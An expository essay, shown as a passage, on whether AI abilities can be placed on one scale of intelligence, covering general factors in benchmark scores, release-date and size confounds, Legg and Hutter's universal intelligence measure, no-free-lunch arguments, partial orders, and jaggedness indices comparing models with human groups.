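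Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic, however. After the first component is removed, a model that scores above the others on one benchmark has to score below them on another, because its remaining scores must cancel out. With five benchmarks of equal weight and equal remaining variance, the average correlation has to be −1/4, and Krakauer found an average of −0.24. The grouping into two pairs may well be real, but the negative average is not evidence that training a model in science makes it worse at math.

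Predicting scores tests more directly whether one number is enough. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using each model's average on those eleven and then using three factors extracted from them. He extracted the factors without using data from the models whose scores he was predicting. On the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the average alone accounted for 77.1% of the variation and the three factors for 80.8%. The improvement was small but statistically significant. The mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on scores with a variance of 1. The factors also predicted scores better than the average did on seven of the eight other benchmarks.

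The advantage held for two methods that add up weighted scores. It reversed for two others that use decision trees, which sort models by whether each score is above or below some threshold. The tree methods predicted the work benchmarks less well overall, so Zhu gives more weight to the first pair. The reversal still means that the case for extra factors depends partly on the choice of method, though the case for a strong first factor doesn't, because a plain average already provides most of the predictive accuracy.

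### Does the factor measure capability or the calendar?

The main objection to all this evidence is that models released years apart differ on nearly everything. A 2019 model will do worse than a 2025 model at maths, coding, translation and chess puzzles, so scores for those skills will rise together in a table that contains both, even if the skills are otherwise unrelated. Epoch AI warns of this problem in its own correlations, which tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover models released over many years.

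The effect can be large. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. If date accounted for half the variance in each of twelve benchmarks and nothing else connected them, every pair would correlate at 0.5, and the first component would hold 54% of the total variance, about the same share as in human test scores.

Researchers can adjust for this by estimating the score expected of a model from a given date on each benchmark, then analysing only how far each model is above or below that score. When Krakauer did so, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but it was still the only component that parallel analysis would keep. The benchmarks still correlated at 0.71 on average, so models that scored higher than expected for their date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

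In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall, so the data are consistent with both no change and a fall twice as large. When Zhu kept only one row for each model, the share started higher, at 90.2%, and fell by 24.1 points. Parallel analysis still kept a single factor after the main adjustment.

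Another way to limit the effect of release date is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four released after that. Krakauer takes the decline as a sign that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. It may be, but the last figure comes from four models on four benchmarks, too few for any test of significance, and the first period lasted a year, long enough for release date to affect the result.

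A factor that orders models may partly reflect their size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 downloadable models on 19 sets of reasoning questions, from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as they swap places. Parallel analysis supported five factors, and the first accounted for 72% of the common variance. Models with more parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) scored higher on this factor, and size accounted for 47% of its variation. Kearns suspected that the factor was mostly a stand-in for size. After he removed the effect of size from each set of scores, the average correlation between them fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the correlation remained.

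Kearns also built a model in which size feeds into the factors directly, and the dominant factor split into two, with 41% and 36% of the common variance. The split seems to come from the way he had converted the scores, rather than from size. Before fitting the model, he had put them on a scale that stretches differences near the top and the bottom. Almost the same split (41% and 37%) appeared when he used the converted scores but left size out, so the result may not support his suspicion.

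### Progress that comes with time

As Zhu says, later models have newer data, better algorithms and more training after the initial phase, and adjusting for date removes the effect of these real improvements along with everything else that changes from year to year. Similarly, if children aged five to fifteen take vocabulary and arithmetic tests, their scores will correlate strongly, mostly because both rise with age. Removing the effect of age shows whether a child who is ahead of her classmates in one subject is also ahead in the other, but it also removes the real difference in ability between five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds.

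Whether to adjust for release date therefore depends on what someone wants to know. A company choosing between two models released in the same month needs the adjusted results, in which the general factor is probably weaker and particular strengths matter more. Someone asking how far AI has come since 2023 needs the unadjusted results, because the adjustment would remove the progress they want to measure.

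It is harder to adjust for how developers build their models. Nearly all language models use the same basic design and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Developers also work to improve their models on the benchmarks customers look at, whereas nobody designs people to do well on Spearman's tests. The thousands of models in Kearns's data come from a leaderboard with only 64 distinct architectures, so many are closely related. A general factor found among such models might not appear among systems built differently.

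Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be developed separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Go programs such as AlphaGo, which could only play Go, fit the contingent world. The early large language models fit the deep world better, since training them only to predict the next word made them good at many tasks that had needed specialised programs.

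The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks with many steps, and its models were not also exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI thinks the money developers spend on specialised training material is stronger evidence, because a single underlying ability would make much of that spending unnecessary. A good test would be a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. If scores on it followed the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. Such a benchmark is hard to find, because outsiders do not know what the training data contained.

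The difference matters for forecasts that extend the trend. If the factor is deep, progress on today's benchmarks should carry over to tasks nobody has measured. If it is contingent, a skill improves only while someone works to improve it, and neglected skills can stagnate while the index rises.

### Models compared with models

The rows in all these tables are AI models, so the correlations depend only on how the models differ from one another. Suppose three models score 20, 30 and 40 on a maths test, and 50, 60 and 70 on a driving test. The two columns correlate perfectly, and one factor orders the models without error. If people average 10 in maths and 90 in driving, all three models are better than the average person at maths and worse at driving. The correlation would be the same if the two human averages were swapped.

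The analysis can miss a weakness that all models share. If every model scores zero at tidying a child's bedroom, the scores on that task don't vary, so they can't correlate with other scores or affect the general factor. The factor can rank AI models against each other, but comparing them with people requires human scores on the same tasks, including those that every model fails.

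## Whether a single scale of intelligence can exist in principle

Human scores on every task would still leave open how to combine them into one number. Two philosophers argue that there is no right way to do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject what they call the linear model, in which every intelligent being has a place, at least roughly, on a line from less to more intelligent. Their argument runs as follows:

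1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. The number of possible goals and environments is huge, and a system can do well in some while doing badly in others.
3. There is no non-arbitrary way to list them, to decide where one ends and the next begins, or to say how much each should count.
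4. Any single number therefore depends on arbitrary choices, and other choices that are just as reasonable would give a very different number.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, and it is far from obvious that this belongs in the same total as solving word puzzles. Leaving it out would exclude a large part of what human brains do, while including it means deciding how many word puzzles it is worth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if one formula rates a system's intelligence at 3.56, another, about equally plausible formula will always give a very different result.

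One option is to count only the things people do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this is arbitrary too. People cannot sense electric fields in water, work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, or survive long in the deep sea. A dolphin could devise a test of general intelligence that every human would fail. This reply has less force against someone who only wants to know when AI will be able to do people's jobs, because human tasks are the right ones to count for that purpose. But that person still has to decide how much each task should count.

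### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest calling an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses resemble a typical person's, and "strange" to the extent that they differ. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and AI is stranger than either because it shares neither our evolutionary history nor our biology. A strange intelligence can be weak or strong.

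They build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI systems that are superhuman at one or more tasks and subhuman at others. Schneider puts today's chatbots in this group, because they can do far more than a chess program but still fail at some things most adults find easy. She warns that people who expect AI to become just like a person before it becomes superintelligent could be caught off guard.

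Someone who believes in a single scale can accept all this. In Alexander's averaging explanation, a machine passes human level without ever resembling a person, just as hikers who take different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that human level is a fixed point, because it depends on how much weight each ability gets. A machine might have passed human level years ago under one set of weights and still be well short of it under another.

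Their view also affects what people should conclude from a single result. People fall for optical illusions, but nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. Likewise, KataGo's errors with ring-shaped groups do not make it a poor Go player. A high IQ test score is equally weak evidence of an AI system's other abilities. Such scores may go along with a broader set of skills in people, but that does not show that they do in AI systems.

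### Adding up every possible environment

The most ambitious attempt at a principled scale starts from almost the same definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid choosing a list of tasks by including every environment that a computer program can describe, and they use a mathematical rule to set the weights. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in *E*.

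- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. Its rewards define the goal.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
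- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit one about a millionth.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much pattern something has. A short program can print a trillion zeros, but a trillion random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves.

Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an intelligent person would bet on the simpler rule. An agent that doesn't know what kind of environment it is in has to make similar bets, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward good ones.

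The results are sensible in easy cases. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well only at chess, which has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment. A very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher, since it can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter do not know how people would score. They suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

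The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment it could be in and picks the action with the best expected result. No real computer could run it. AIXI also starts with no knowledge of the Earth, so it would drive poorly at first. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. A score across all possible environments may therefore be a poor measure of performance in the few that people care about.

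The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler ones more weight.

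### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one command in one language may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a "reference machine", which is in effect a choice of programming language.

Switching languages changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But the weights depend exponentially on *K*, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

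Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of language can distort the scores. Suppose that in one environment, one first action brings the maximum reward forever and any other brings nothing. We can choose a language that gives this environment an extremely short description and makes the description of every other environment about ten bits longer than before. The first environment then has 99.9% of the weight. An agent that happens to make the right first choice scores above 0.999, and one that makes the wrong choice scores below 0.001, however well either does elsewhere.

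Leike and Hutter use constructions like this to prove that a suitable language can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to zero. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, another language can bring the score arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

These languages are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter agree. Legg and Hutter had already accepted that rankings can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" language for this purpose. Requiring a short translation to some standard language doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard.

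The result therefore shows that mathematics alone cannot single out one correct scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's fourth step also requires that sensible scales disagree a lot, which the result does not establish.

### No free lunch

Some critics go further and argue that no system can be better than another in general, usually citing the "no free lunch" theorems. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers methods that search for the best of a finite set of options, such as the shortest route for a delivery van. It proves that any two methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, provided every problem counts equally and both methods check the same number of options. A method that is better on some problems must therefore be worse, on average, on the rest. For example, a method that looks for the highest point by always walking downhill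 does as well, on average, as one that walks uphill.

A related theorem covers learning from examples, and coin tosses show why it holds. Four tosses can produce sixteen sequences. Suppose two people see the first three results of each sequence. One always predicts that the fourth will match the third, and the other always predicts the opposite. Every opening of three tosses is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another, so each person is right in exactly eight of the sixteen. No rule can do better, because across the sixteen sequences the first three tosses carry no information about the fourth.

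*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no general-purpose learning method exists. That conclusion would follow only if every possible problem were equally likely. Wolpert and Macready say that the problems people face are never spread out so evenly. But they add that patterns in those problems are a reason to prefer one method over another only if the method suits those particular patterns.

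Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems are alike in being simple in Kolmogorov's sense. Of all possible strings of a given length, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, yet real data sets usually compress well. The researchers also trained neural networks designed for recognising images on tables of data about things like flight delays, rearranged into the shape of a picture. The networks still learned to make useful predictions, although the tables looked nothing like photographs.

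The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a system that is good at a very wide range of real tasks. It also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because that measure gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. But knowing that real problems tend to be simple doesn't tell us how much weight to give a problem about flight delays relative to one about photographs.

### Are people generally intelligent?

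Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even people are specialists. Evolution made us good at the tasks our ancestors needed to survive, and we seem general to ourselves because we can't see what we are missing. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history. He is very good for a human, but an ordinary computer can now play far better. They say that people, including Carlsen, are bad at chess by that standard.

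The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had been saying this for some time. "Humans are highly specialized," he told an audience at Columbia University, as reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed, and Elon Musk sided with him. Hassabis said LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means doing well across all computable environments. Hassabis made the more modest claim that a brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

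Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time, memory or attention, and that within their real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, since Hassabis describes what a brain could do without those limits and LeCun describes what it does with them. Neither claim helps much in ranking minds, because an old laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable. And measured against all possible problems, every mind is specialized, including any AI people could build.

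Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to drop general intelligence as a goal and aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". They define this as AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

They support this partly with the no-free-lunch theorem, which provides little support here for the reasons Goldblum and colleagues give. They also argue that a system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each. This is true, but the loss is smaller when learning one task helps with another. Even if we measure learning speed, someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and whether a system that learns chemistry in a day and cooking in a year is more adaptable than one that takes a month over each.

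### Separating breadth from height

Part of the disagreement arises because "general intelligence" can mean both how much a system can do and how evenly its abilities are spread. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed measuring the two separately. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) uses that method to argue that AI researchers should measure generality rather than intelligence.

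The method begins with a curve that shows how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty. Suppose one system can do every kind of task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Another can do half of all kinds of task up to difficulty 10 and none of the rest. Both reach difficulty 5 on average, so they have the same capability. But the standard deviation of their limits across kinds of task is 0 for the first system and 5 for the second. Generality is the reciprocal of this spread, so the first system is far more general.

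Dhar and colleagues calculate the spread from the difficulties of the tasks a system can do, rather than from the system's limits. By their formula, a system that can do everything up to difficulty 10 has a larger spread than one that can do everything up to difficulty 5, and so counts as less general. Calculating the spread from the limits, as in the example above, avoids this.

Two numbers describe an uneven system better than one, but they still depend on a common scale of difficulty. Dhar and colleagues define difficulty by the resources needed to solve a task, which differ between people and machines. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, while folding a shirt is easy for a person and hard for a machine. If difficulty means difficulty for people, then people will look general almost by definition, because tasks will count as easy or hard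 according to whether people can do them.

### How much the weights matter

Arbitrary weights are a serious problem only if different weights lead to different answers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly accept this. They say a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", which leaves open what happens when the correlations are strong.

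Suppose a group of models takes twelve tests, with scores converted so that each test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the group. Every pair of tests has the same correlation, *r*. One analyst ranks the models by their total on six of the tests, and another ranks them by their total on the other six, so the two disagree completely about which tests should count.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every pair, with each pair counted twice. Each analyst's total contains six tests with a variance of 1 and fifteen pairs with a covariance of *r*, so its variance is 6 + 30*r*. The covariance between the two totals comes from matching each of the first six tests with each of the other six, which makes 36*r*. The correlation between the totals is therefore

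36*r* / (6 + 30*r*) = 6*r* / (1 + 5*r*).

The correlation between two totals of *k* tests each is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between individual tests. With six tests in each total and the average correlation of 0.79 that Zhu found between AI benchmarks, this is 4.74/4.95, or about 0.96. If the correlation between tests were only 0.1, it would be 0.6/1.5, or 0.4.

| Correlation between tests | Totals of 1 test each | Totals of 6 tests each | Totals of 50 tests each |
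|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

If the totals follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.96 means the two analysts agree about 91% of the time on which of two randomly chosen models is better. With a correlation of 0.4, they agree 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A long list of tests makes the weights unimportant, as in the last column, only if the two analysts' lists are related to each other. If one analyst uses fifty written tests, the other uses fifty tests of physical skill, and written scores are unrelated to physical ones, the correlation between the totals is zero however many tests of each kind they add.

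So for ranking language models on the usual benchmarks, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's third step can be true without mattering much. Comparing AI with people is different, because the correlation of 0.79 describes only how models differ from one another. Suppose model A scores 90 out of 100 on exam questions and 10 on household tasks, model B scores 80 and 8, and a person scores 50 and 70. If exams have weight *w* and household tasks have weight 1 − *w*, model A's total is 10 + 80*w* and the person's is 70 − 20*w*. Model A beats model B whatever the weights, but it beats the person only if exams count for more than 60%.

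### Better at everything on the list

Model A outranks model B whatever the weights because it is better at both kinds of task. This suggests a way to compare systems without choosing weights. One system outranks another only if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. If each is better at something, neither outranks the other. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked.

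The rule is strict because a system that is behind on even one task would be behind overall if someone put nearly all the weight on that task.

Ranking one model above another only when it wins every test leaves many pairs unranked, even when the tests correlate strongly. If two models take twelve unrelated tests, the chance that one of them wins all twelve is 1 in 2,048. If the tests have a correlation of 0.79 and scores follow a bell curve, the chance rises to about 42%. In the other 58% of pairs, each model wins at least one test, so saying which is better requires deciding how much each test counts, though most reasonable weightings will agree.

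A partial order still needs a list of tasks, and including every possible task would make the order useless. Leike and Hutter prove that if every computable environment counts, no agent outranks any other. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second, and another does the reverse. For example, an agent that does nothing is the best possible one in an environment that punishes every movement. People can rank one agent above another only by excluding such environments, which requires a judgement about what matters.

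With a sensible list, the ranking is clear early and late in AI's development. A machine that is worse than a person at everything on the list ranks below that person, and one that is better at everything ranks above. In between, the machine is better at some things and worse at others, so neither ranks above the other, and this period can be long. In the earlier example of a machine that masters one of twenty sub-abilities each year, the machine's average takes 6.7 years to go from one standard deviation below the human average to one above. But the machine overtakes an average person on its first sub-ability after six months and on its last after nineteen and a half years, so the two can't be ranked for nineteen years.

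*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, an online post, makes a similar complaint about diagrams like Yudkowsky's. Its author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, though the model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages. A commenter then tried the same request on OpenAI's o3, which succeeded. Another commenter accepted that AI abilities are uneven but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, a single line would show the long-term trend well enough.

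That defence depends on the word "almost". If people remain better at even one task, the machine does not outrank them under the strict rule, however far ahead it is on the rest. Ignoring that task means giving it no weight.

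## How uneven AI abilities are when measured against people

People are still better than AI at many tasks, and AI's mix of strengths and weaknesses is usually called "jagged". Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term in a 2023 study of how AI affects workers' productivity, describing a "jagged frontier" between the work AI could do and the work it couldn't. The frontier did not match people's sense of what is hard, so a worker could easily trust AI with a task it couldn't do. Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the term, gives newer examples in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. AI can be excellent at difficult maths or diagnosing patients, yet bad at fairly simple visual puzzles or running a vending machine.

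Researchers have since tried to measure jaggedness. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) treat a model as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the typical human pattern. Most adults recognise a friend's face easily but cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, so a machine with the same strength and weakness would not count as jagged. Individual people are uneven too, so they compare models with the average of many people.

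### The jaggedness index

The calculation starts with a list of *N* tasks. For each one, Morris and colleagues work out the model's z-score and cut off extreme values at a limit *C*, such as 3:

*z*ᵢ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ))

Here *x*ᵢ is the model's score on task *i*, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of people's scores on that task. With *C* = 3, a model ten standard deviations above the human average counts the same as one three above it. The list of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile.

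The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the numbers in that profile, where *z̄* is their mean:

*J* = √((1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²)

*J* is 0 if the model is equally far ahead of people on every task, or equally far behind. It reaches its maximum, *C*, if half the z-scores are +*C* and half are −*C*. We can use *J* to distinguish machines with the same mean. A machine with a mean of 0 and a *J* of 0 performs like an average person on every task. Alexander's driverless car of 2017, with its great strengths and weaknesses, might also have a mean near 0, but its *J* would be large. Morris and colleagues describe this difference by saying that human-level AI need not be human-like.

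Two Google models and two tests illustrate the method. AIME 2025 is an American maths contest with 15 questions. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid of coloured squares. People's scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 questions in the contest and 22.8 percentage points on the puzzles.

| | Maths score | Maths z-score | Puzzle score | Puzzle z-score | Mean z-score | *J* |
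|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths z-score, for example, is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. With only two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the z-scores, so here it is (1.99 + 1.02)/2 = 1.50. If people's scores follow a bell curve, this model would be in about the top 3% in maths and the bottom 16% on the puzzles. A person about half a standard deviation above average at both would have the same mean z-score, 0.49.

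The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved much more on the puzzles than in maths. Part of the fall in *J* from 1.50 to 0.91 happened because Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly reached the top of the maths test, which left little room for improvement. Full marks would be a z-score of 2.50 in the maths contest and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model that made no mistakes on either test would still have a *J* of 0.47.

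Two tasks are too few to establish how jagged a model is, and Morris and colleagues present them only as an illustration. The two human samples also differ. AIME entrants have to qualify by doing well in an earlier contest, so they are much better at maths than most people, but nobody had to qualify for the puzzles. Compared with the general public, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have a maths z-score above 3, which the limit would reduce to 3. Its mean would then be 0.99 and its *J* 2.01, while Gemini 3 Pro's *J* would be 1.26.

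The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. If the list had ten maths contests with the same result and one set of puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's *J* would be 0.86 and its mean 1.72, although the model would be no different. Morris and colleagues discuss several ways to draw up a list. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, can be short enough to read at a glance, but it may leave out skills that people lack. A list of practical skills is easier to connect with jobs but can be enormous; the European Commission's catalogue has about 14,000 skills. A third option is to count the tasks people give to AI, though these change as AI improves.

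To interpret *J*, we also need to know how uneven one person's scores usually are. Suppose everyone in a population takes both tests, scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between the tests is 0.3. The difference between a person's two z-scores then has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.3), or 1.18. About one person in ninety would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about one in eight at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model's unevenness on these two tests would therefore not be very unusual for a person.

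### Why people don't fit on the models' axis

The jaggedness index needs human scores on every task, which few benchmarks have. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab avoided this problem by placing groups of people on the same scale as the models, but it left out eight tests that people find easy. With those tests included, average people came out as more capable than specialists.

The scale rated a test as harder if AI models did worse on it. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which models did badly, so their good scores ranked them high on the scale. Better-educated groups had mostly taken difficult science tests. When the lab filled in some of the missing scores with its own estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, so missing data partly explains why they had ranked lower.

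Complete data would not solve the whole problem. If capability were a single scale, whoever ranked higher should do better on every test. In one study, ordinary people averaged 77% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Highly educated people scored only 22% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of graduate-level science questions, when the questions were outside their field, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41% of the puzzles, and leading models were scoring 85–88% on the science questions, according to Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. People did better on the puzzles and models did better on the science questions, so no single ranking fits both results.

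### Four axes and nine groups of people

At the end of August 2026 the lab produced a new version with four axes. Each test-taker, whether a model or a group of people, has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each test has four weights, *a*₁ to *a*₄, which show how much it draws on each ability. The expected score is

score = *g* + (1 − *g*) · σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *D*)

where *D* is the test's difficulty, *g* is the score from pure guessing, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. A visual puzzle might have a large weight on the first ability and almost none on the second, while a chemistry exam has the reverse. A person can then be ahead of a model on the puzzle and behind it on the exam.

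Four of the nine human groups are average people, skilled generalists (educated people working outside their field), domain experts and top performers. Two more are groups of high-school students, and the other three are committees, whose scores come from several people's combined answers.

The lab named each axis after the tests that depend on it most. "Agentic" tests require a model to carry out a long piece of work instead of answering a question. The forecasts extend the best models' recent trend, measured over a year and a half.

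| Axis | Typical tests | Best models in August 2026 | Where the trend leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI-1 | Above average people, close to skilled generalists | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, chemistry and biology questions, research-level maths | Above all nine groups | No human group left to pass |
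| Agentic capabilities | Software work, freelance projects | Close to skilled generalists | Past committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question-answering tests | Reading and general-knowledge questions | Below people, but only by inference | No forecast |

We can learn little about current AI from the last row, because nobody has run a leading model on the tests that best define that axis. The last models tested on them date from mid-2024 or earlier, and most of those already scored around 90%.

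There is good evidence that one axis is too few. The lab tested each version on scores left out of the fitting, and the version with four axes predicted them far better than the version with one. Most of that improvement remained when the lab removed its extra assumptions about people and model families.

The position of people on each axis is much less certain. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and test have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, several arrangements of abilities and weights fit equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation gave two different sets of axes. The lab got a consistent set only by adding two assumptions. The first favors results in which each new model in a family is better than the last, though the data can outweigh it. The second is a strict requirement that experts be at least as good as generalists, and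 committees at least as good as their members, on all four abilities.

That second assumption is doubtful outside an expert's own subject. A chemistry professor may be no better at visual puzzles than an educated person in another field, and could be worse at using unfamiliar software. Experts therefore outrank generalists on the puzzle axis partly because of the lab's assumption.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, people were lower on the agentic axis than in the other six, so AI would soon pass every group. They were higher on the puzzle axis, where the best models were still below average people. Both placements fit the scores equally well. The dates in the table come from the six runs that agreed, and their 95% intervals extend several years past those dates, in some cases to 2035.

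On the science axis, every model since 2023 is above every human group, although specialists were still well ahead on GPQA itself late that year. The axis probably gives a lot of weight to remembering facts from a whole field. No chemist knows every branch of chemistry, and on one set of chemistry questions, specialists with doctorates scored 43% while the best model scored 81%. The lab itself warns that being ahead on this axis does not mean being better at science.

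### Profiles built from what tasks demand

The four axes and the general factor come from patterns in scores, so they can change whenever new models or tests are added. Another approach is to choose a list of abilities in advance and judge how much of each a question requires. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, illustrate this with the high jump. We can predict whether an athlete will clear the next bar if we know its height and that she can jump two metres, but not if we know only that she clears 85% of her jumps.

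*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 15 language models. Its method, ADeLe, has 18 scales for things like reasoning, attention and knowledge of different subjects. A language model uses written descriptions of the levels to rate how much each question demands on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The ADeLe Team's *ADeLe v1.0* lists 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, all rated this way. A model's profile shows the level at which it starts to fail on each scale.

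The profiles predict individual successes and failures fairly well. When ADeLe compared a question that a model got right with one that it got wrong, both from a kind of task the method had not seen before, it gave the first a higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. ADeLe also showed that many benchmarks test abilities other than the ones they are meant to. For instance, an exam in medical calculations may depend heavily on factual knowledge, so a model that calculates well can still fail it.

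Language models can be jagged and still have only one to three underlying abilities, because one factor can rank models against each other even if they all differ from people in the same way. The ADeLe Team, however, argue that these two claims are inconsistent.

ADeLe does have a weakness when it comes to people. Its levels are supposed to reflect how rare an ability is, with each level about ten times rarer than the one before, but Zhou and colleagues had not checked this against human scores. Romero and colleagues tried to do so. They took questions from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study, and estimated what share *p* of the world's population would answer each one correctly. A question's level is then

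*L* = −log(*p*)/log(*B*)

where *B* is the number of times rarer each level is than the last. If *B* is 10, one person in a hundred can answer a level-2 question.

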